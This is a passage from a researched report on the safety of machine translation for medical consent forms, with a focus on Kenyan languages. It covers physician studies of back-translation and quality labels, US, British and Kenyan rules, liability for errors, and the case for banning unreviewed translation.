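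The 65 physicians in the experiment knew no Chinese. They first went through all the sentences without help, deciding whether they would give each translation to a patient and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. They then repeated the task, 35 of them with a back-translation by Google Translate and 30 with the quality label. The main measure rewarded confidence in correct decisions and penalised it in wrong ones:

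> score = average over all sentences of (+ confidence / 5 if correct, − confidence / 5 if wrong)

A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100%. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2% to 19.6%, a statistically significant gain. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9% to 8.6%, which could easily be due to chance.

For dangerous translations, the order reversed. The table gives the share of physicians who made the correct decision about six of them.

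| Subject of the sentence | Possible harm | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| which epilepsy medicines to take | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| the doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
| a knee the surgeons had drained | high | 91% | 37% |
| drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| why the patient had fainted | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| not drinking or driving on a painkiller | moderate | 71% | 43% |

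The labels explain much of this. Of the nine translations that could do moderate harm or worse, the software labeled two as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of its meaning. Both high-harm translations were among those five. A physician who believed the label would have given a patient the wrong antibiotic instructions.

Back-translation did not improve the overall score because the physicians who used it did worse than the others on sound translations. They may therefore have caught some of the dangerous ones only because they were more suspicious of every translation. Neither aid was reliable for a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin. Only 31% of physicians made the right decision with back-translation and 23% with the label, although the possible harm in that case was mild.

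For a sterilisation that can wait, back-translation is the better of the two aids, because rejecting a sound translation takes up some of the hospital's time, while accepting a bad one could lead to the woman losing her fertility. Distrusting the translation is less useful in a clinic where nobody else can translate.

The experiment covered one language pair and one translation system, and Chinese has far more text online than Dholuo. Mehandru and colleagues also told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. The same decisions would carry much more risk in a consent discussion without an interpreter. The physicians said they wanted a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where any errors were, and medically useful error categories, little of which a single quality score provides.

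### Approved phrases and terms

A hospital can avoid checking every new translation by approving some wording in advance. Clinicians write the sentences they need most often, a professional translates them, another speaker checks them, and an app displays or plays the approved version. The woman would hear the same correct Dholuo for "This operation is permanent" whichever nurse was on duty.

Approved phrases may not cover a patient's questions. If she asks whether the operation will affect her epilepsy, there may be no approved answer. A selection of correct sentences can also mislead, for example if the nurse plays the one about risks but skips the one about refusing. Approved phrases therefore suit the fixed core of a consent explanation, with an interpreter handling the questions.

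Retrieval is more flexible. The software searches a store of vetted terms or translations for entries that match the English text, then gives them to the language model along with that text. This can supply a word the model would otherwise get wrong, but the model can still leave out a "not". If the store has no matching entry, the model translates without this help.

In *A human in the loop evaluation of generative artificial intelligence*, Greyling, Joubert and colleagues (2026) combined retrieval with human review to translate medicine instructions for South African pharmacies. They built their tool with OpenAI's ChatGPT Builder and gave it the section of an officially approved patient leaflet that normally covers what to know before taking the medicine. The tool translated the text into Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu and siSwati, and linguists scored the output for accuracy, fluency and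 cultural fit. The researchers then refined the tool, and the linguists scored its translation of a comparable passage from a new leaflet.

| Language | Critical error rate in round two, relative to round one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| siSwati | 0.57 | 0.38–0.86 |
| isiZulu | 0.58 | 0.43–0.79 |
| isiXhosa | 10.34 | 7.34–14.57 |
| Afrikaans | no critical errors to compare | – |

The refinement seems to have removed about two-fifths of the critical errors in siSwati and isiZulu, but the critical error rate in isiXhosa rose tenfold. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the isiXhosa rate must have started below 10%, so the tool got much worse at a language it had handled fairly well. IsiXhosa and isiZulu are similar enough that their speakers can largely understand each other.

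The new leaflet may have been harder to translate into isiXhosa, and the study did not test an unrefined version of the tool on the same text. Even so, a change that helps one language may not help a neighbouring one. A Kenyan hospital that adjusted its system to improve the Kikuyu output would need to retest the Dholuo output before using it. The linguists judged only the texts, so their scores do not show whether patients would take the medicine correctly.

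### Review by a translator

A qualified translator reads both languages, so she can catch errors that the other safeguards miss. She compares the machine's draft with the English sentence by sentence, corrects it and approves the final text. Briva-Iglesias reports that Brewster and colleagues (2025) found reviewed drafts to be at least as good as professional translations and much faster to produce.

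Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, warn that correcting a poor draft can take more effort than translating from scratch. They suggest starting with documents and languages that the software handles well, such as routine Spanish discharge summaries, and leaving harder ones, such as a Korean consent form for surgery, to people. By that standard, a human translator should probably write the first draft of a Dholuo or Kikuyu consent form.

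Reviewers can also become used to approving drafts. Lopez and colleagues propose that the software should sometimes prompt the translator to justify leaving a sentence unchanged, as hospital systems prompt doctors to justify a risky combination of medicines. Fluent errors are the main danger here. Carpuat and colleagues report that awkward wording lowers ordinary users' trust more than wrong meaning does. A tired reviewer may likewise polish a clumsy but accurate sentence and approve a smooth one that wrongly describes the operation as reversible.

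Professional translators make harmful errors too, so a second speaker of the language should read the final translated consent form without seeing the English and explain what she would be agreeing to.

### The American rule on human review

The United States has made this review compulsory for important texts. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* sets out 45 CFR 92.201, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

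- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A surgical consent form meets all of them. For spoken communication, a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. It generally may not rely on a child or an unqualified adult, except temporarily in an emergency. An adult companion may also interpret if the patient requests it in private with a qualified interpreter present and the arrangement is appropriate.

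In its letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), the US health department (HHS) interprets the rule to mean that when a doctor proposes a treatment, the interpreter must make sure the patient fully understands the consequences of accepting or rejecting it. In an emergency, staff may use a machine translation immediately if a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. This is sensible for a question about chest pain, but a check after an operation comes too late to protect the patient's decision to consent, although it could reveal an error that someone should explain to her.

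Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, notes that in May 2024 the department declined to make hospitals review every machine translation or tell patients when they use one. Its letter seven months later advised warning patients that an unreviewed translation may contain errors. California already requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no human has reviewed. As of May 2026, the state was also considering a bill, AB 1242, under which unreviewed AI output would not count as a translation.

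The review rule has survived recent changes to the law. A federal court struck down other parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but HHS announced in June 2026 that the ruling affected only provisions on gender identity and that it would still enforce the protections based on national origin. The text of 92.201 was in force on July 20, 2026. Three days later, HHS (2026) announced the end of "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, an older civil-rights law. That liability had covered practices that discriminate in effect but not in intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately. The change does not alter the wording of 92.201, but it removes one legal argument patients could use against a hospital that neglects their language.

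### Britain and the ethics committees

England, unlike the United States, has advice rather than a rule. On May 27, 2025, NHS England published an *Improvement framework* for translation and interpreting in the health service. Digital Health's *NHSE warns that AI translation apps could impact patient safety* (2025) reports NHS England's concern about translation apps that staff already use widely. The framework recommends a national policy briefing, which, according to Practice Business' *NHS Urges Caution Over AI Translation Use*, would set out when AI tools are appropriate and when staff should use something else. Professional Interpreters Alliance's *Improvement framework* (2025) reproduces the framework's advice that each hospital trust should make a senior director accountable for translation quality and have a board-level committee oversee it.

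Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 British public service workers in which 33% had already used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Few had any training, and many used their own phones.

Ethics committees can be stricter about research consent forms. Many American university committees do not accept a form that only software has translated, and ask for a qualified translator's certificate or an independent back-translation. Kenyan committees commonly ask for a back-translation too, but a researcher could now produce one in seconds by running the same program in both directions. The two English texts might match closely but show little about the translation's accuracy. Committees could address this by asking for the names of the people who translated the form in each direction and the software they used.

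### Kenyan law on digital health and AI

Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (2023) covers telemedicine, health services by phone and other forms of e-health. Section 43 requires providers of these services to give the client "all the information for the management of his or her health". The Act's e-health provisions do not specify a language or mention translation. A chatbot that explained an operation only in English might therefore comply with this Act but not with section 8 of the Health Act.

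Consent to the use of personal data can be confused with consent to treatment. The Digital Health Act uses "consent" in the first sense, taking its definition from the Data Protection Act. Section 31 requires providers to obtain this consent before they process sensitive data, and lets patients withdraw it. A woman who taps "I agree" in a translation app may have allowed the clinic to process her words, but she has not agreed to a tubal ligation.

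Data protection law also limits which translation tools a clinic may use. A blank consent form contains no personal data, so a hospital can translate it with any service. But a discharge note that gives a patient's name and HIV status contains sensitive data, and the Data Protection Act requires both consent and proper safeguards before such data leaves Kenya for processing. A free translation app on a nurse's phone may well send it abroad.

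Section 40 also makes e-health complementary to existing services, which counts against using a chatbot in place of the consent conversation. Section 6 makes the Digital Health Agency responsible for certifying digital health products. The agency could certify a translation tool separately for each language, so that a tool with excellent Swahili would not be certified for Kikuyu on that basis.

According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), Kenya had no dedicated AI law in force at the time of writing. EY (2026) notes that the government acknowledges this gap in its AI strategy for 2025–2030. A Senate bill sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, which had its first reading on April 2, would create an AI commissioner and sort systems into four levels of risk (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). According to Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence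 Bill, 2026*, the commissioner could inspect systems, impose fines and keep a public register of high-risk ones, and the National Assembly must also consider the bill before it can become law.

Nation.Africa's *Kenya's new AI Bill pushes for strict rules on deepfakes* reports that the bill would require human oversight of all critical automated decisions. Translation might escape this requirement because the software makes no decisions about the patient, even though she may base her own decision on text that no human has checked. A clause naming health translation as high-risk would remove the doubt. Health workers have been able to ask for such changes. HELINA's *Kenya's Health Sector Calls for Smarter AI Regulation* (2026) announces a submission to the Senate on the bill, based on a survey of 22 professionals.

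### Who answers for an error?

Suppose a woman signs a Dholuo consent form that describes sterilisation as reversible, and learns three years later that it isn't. Several people and companies contributed to the mistake.

| Who | Why they might be liable | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | she gave the explanation and relied on the form | the hospital supplied the form and she cannot read Dholuo |
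| The hospital | it has its own duty to inform patients and answers for its staff | it chose a reputable tool and took reasonable steps |
| A translator who reviewed the form | she approved a false statement | the hospital gave her too little time or changed the text later |
| The software company | it supplied the false sentence | its terms warn users not to rely on the output |

The hospital is the most likely to pay damages. In the Marura case, the court refused to let a nursing home rely on a health centre's explanation, so a court would be unlikely to let a hospital rely on an app. The hospital also chose the tool, could have paid for a review, and usually has more money than the nurse. A court can still divide the damages, as Justice Mrima did between the nursing home and the county health executive.

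A nurse who used an approved tool as instructed should have a good defence against a claim of negligence. Her position is weaker if she used her own phone when a Dholuo-speaking colleague was available, or carried on after noticing that the back-translation looked odd.

Suing the software company would be harder. A company that offers a general translation service usually disclaims responsibility for accuracy, and it can also argue that it never offered the service for surgery. This defence is weaker for a company that sells a "medical Kikuyu translator", because it has invited hospitals to rely on the product. European Union rules for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026 treat software as a product, and its manufacturer can be liable without fault. These rules do not bind Kenyan courts, but they may influence the contracts that companies offer outside the EU.

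A human reviewer who signs off an AI translation becomes an obvious person to blame for its errors, even if the hospital paid her to skim 50 pages in an afternoon. Good translators may refuse such work. The reviewer's contract should give her enough time, the English source and the right to reject a draft. The hospital should accept responsibility for anything it changes afterwards.

In *Evidence Report for the NHS*, do Carmo (2025) found no clear guidance on accountability for any of the uses of machine translation identified in the British health service. The report also mentions deaths, serious injuries and operations without proper consent where staff had relied on machine translation that supported communication badly. Poor communication may have been only one cause of these reported harms.

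Whoever is responsible for an error, the patient first has to prove what she was told. A hospital should keep the English text, the exact translation, the name and version of the tool, the date and the reviewer's name. Commercial systems change without notice, so the same app could translate the same sentence differently three years later.

### Should hospitals ban unreviewed translation for consent?

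People who favour a ban start from the premise that patients cannot detect translation errors. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, when the US health department proposed its review rule, it reported that every study it had examined found error rates too high for use in health settings. Those studies predate current models, but the wrong-word errors found since in Tigrinya and Somali would not have changed the department's conclusion.

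Supporters of a ban also worry that any exception managers allow will widen. An app is free and always available, while an interpreter costs money, so an exception meant for when no interpreter exists could come to be used whenever the interpreter is busy. They argue that a ban gives the hospital a reason to hire interpreters, and that there is often time to find one because consent is usually for treatment that can wait.

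Opponents of a ban reply that it does not provide clinics with a translator. In a small clinic at night, the alternative may be the patient's husband, a cleaner who speaks some Dholuo, a two-sentence summary in Swahili, or a form in English. A husband may leave out the failure rate because he doesn't understand it, or the right to refuse because he wants the operation to go ahead. A woman who is hiding her HIV status from her family cannot safely rely on a relative to translate. Software has no stake in her decision and can give her the whole explanation in private. Lopez and colleagues report that hospitals routinely fail to translate vital documents even in the United States, where the law requires language help.

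Existing research does not settle which of these poor options is worse. Briva-Iglesias cites a review by van Lent and colleagues (2025), which found that in complex care, professional interpreters and clinicians who shared the patient's language generally did better than informal interpreters and most digital tools. That is a good reason to prefer a professional, but the dispute is about what to do when none is available.

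The opponents' argument is weaker for Dholuo and Kikuyu than for a language with a few thousand speakers. Millions of Kenyans speak each language, including many nurses, and almost any clinic can make a phone call. At two in the morning, a trained medical interpreter may be hard to find, but the clinic can probably reach a Dholuo-speaking nurse at another hospital. It should at least try to do so before anyone uses an unreviewed translation.

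A ban on relying on unreviewed translation therefore seems right for sterilisation and other serious operations that can wait. The woman can go home with her contraception and come back when somebody can explain the operation. When waiting is dangerous, a ban could do more harm than the software. A clinician should then be free to use the software, with short sentences, a back-translation and a warning that the text may contain mistakes. Afterwards, a speaker of the patient's language should go over everything with the patient.

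### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal by Anyaegbuna and colleagues to judge translation tools by how well patients understand the results. A tool would pass if comprehension were not meaningfully lower than with a certified human translation. For languages with little digital text, independent researchers would have to show this before any hospital used the tool, and would register their studies publicly so that nobody could report only the good results.

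This would be a fair test of whether software can replace a translator, but it would not answer the opponents of a ban, who compare the software with relying on a husband or an English form. A useful Kenyan trial would therefore compare groups given unreviewed machine translation, the help the clinic would otherwise have used, a nurse interpreting by phone, or a professionally reviewed translation. Everyone would answer the same questions about permanence, risks and refusing.

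The size of the trial depends on how much loss of understanding people are willing to accept. If a share *p* of patients understand a fact in both groups, and *d* is the largest acceptable loss, an 80% chance of ruling out a bigger loss takes roughly this many people:

> people per group ≈ 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If 60% of people understand the information and a loss of 10 percentage points is acceptable, each group needs about 380 people. If the acceptable loss is five points, each group needs about 1,500. The researchers should also count false beliefs separately from missing knowledge, because a woman who thinks the operation is reversible is in more danger than one who knows she has not understood.

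Researchers should not collect this evidence by having patients make real decisions about surgery based on an unreviewed translation. They could instead use imagined decisions, as Hibbs and colleagues did in London, or real explanations of low-risk procedures, and have a qualified interpreter correct any misunderstanding before the participant leaves.

Clinics would also have to record how often they look for a speaker of the patient's language and fail to find one, and whether they call interpreters less after they install the software. A complete ban would be hard to defend if patients understood more from the machine translation than from their relatives, and clinics kept calling interpreters. The case for a ban would be strong, even where translators are scarce, if the software left more women believing that sterilisation can be undone, or if clinics stopped calling interpreters.
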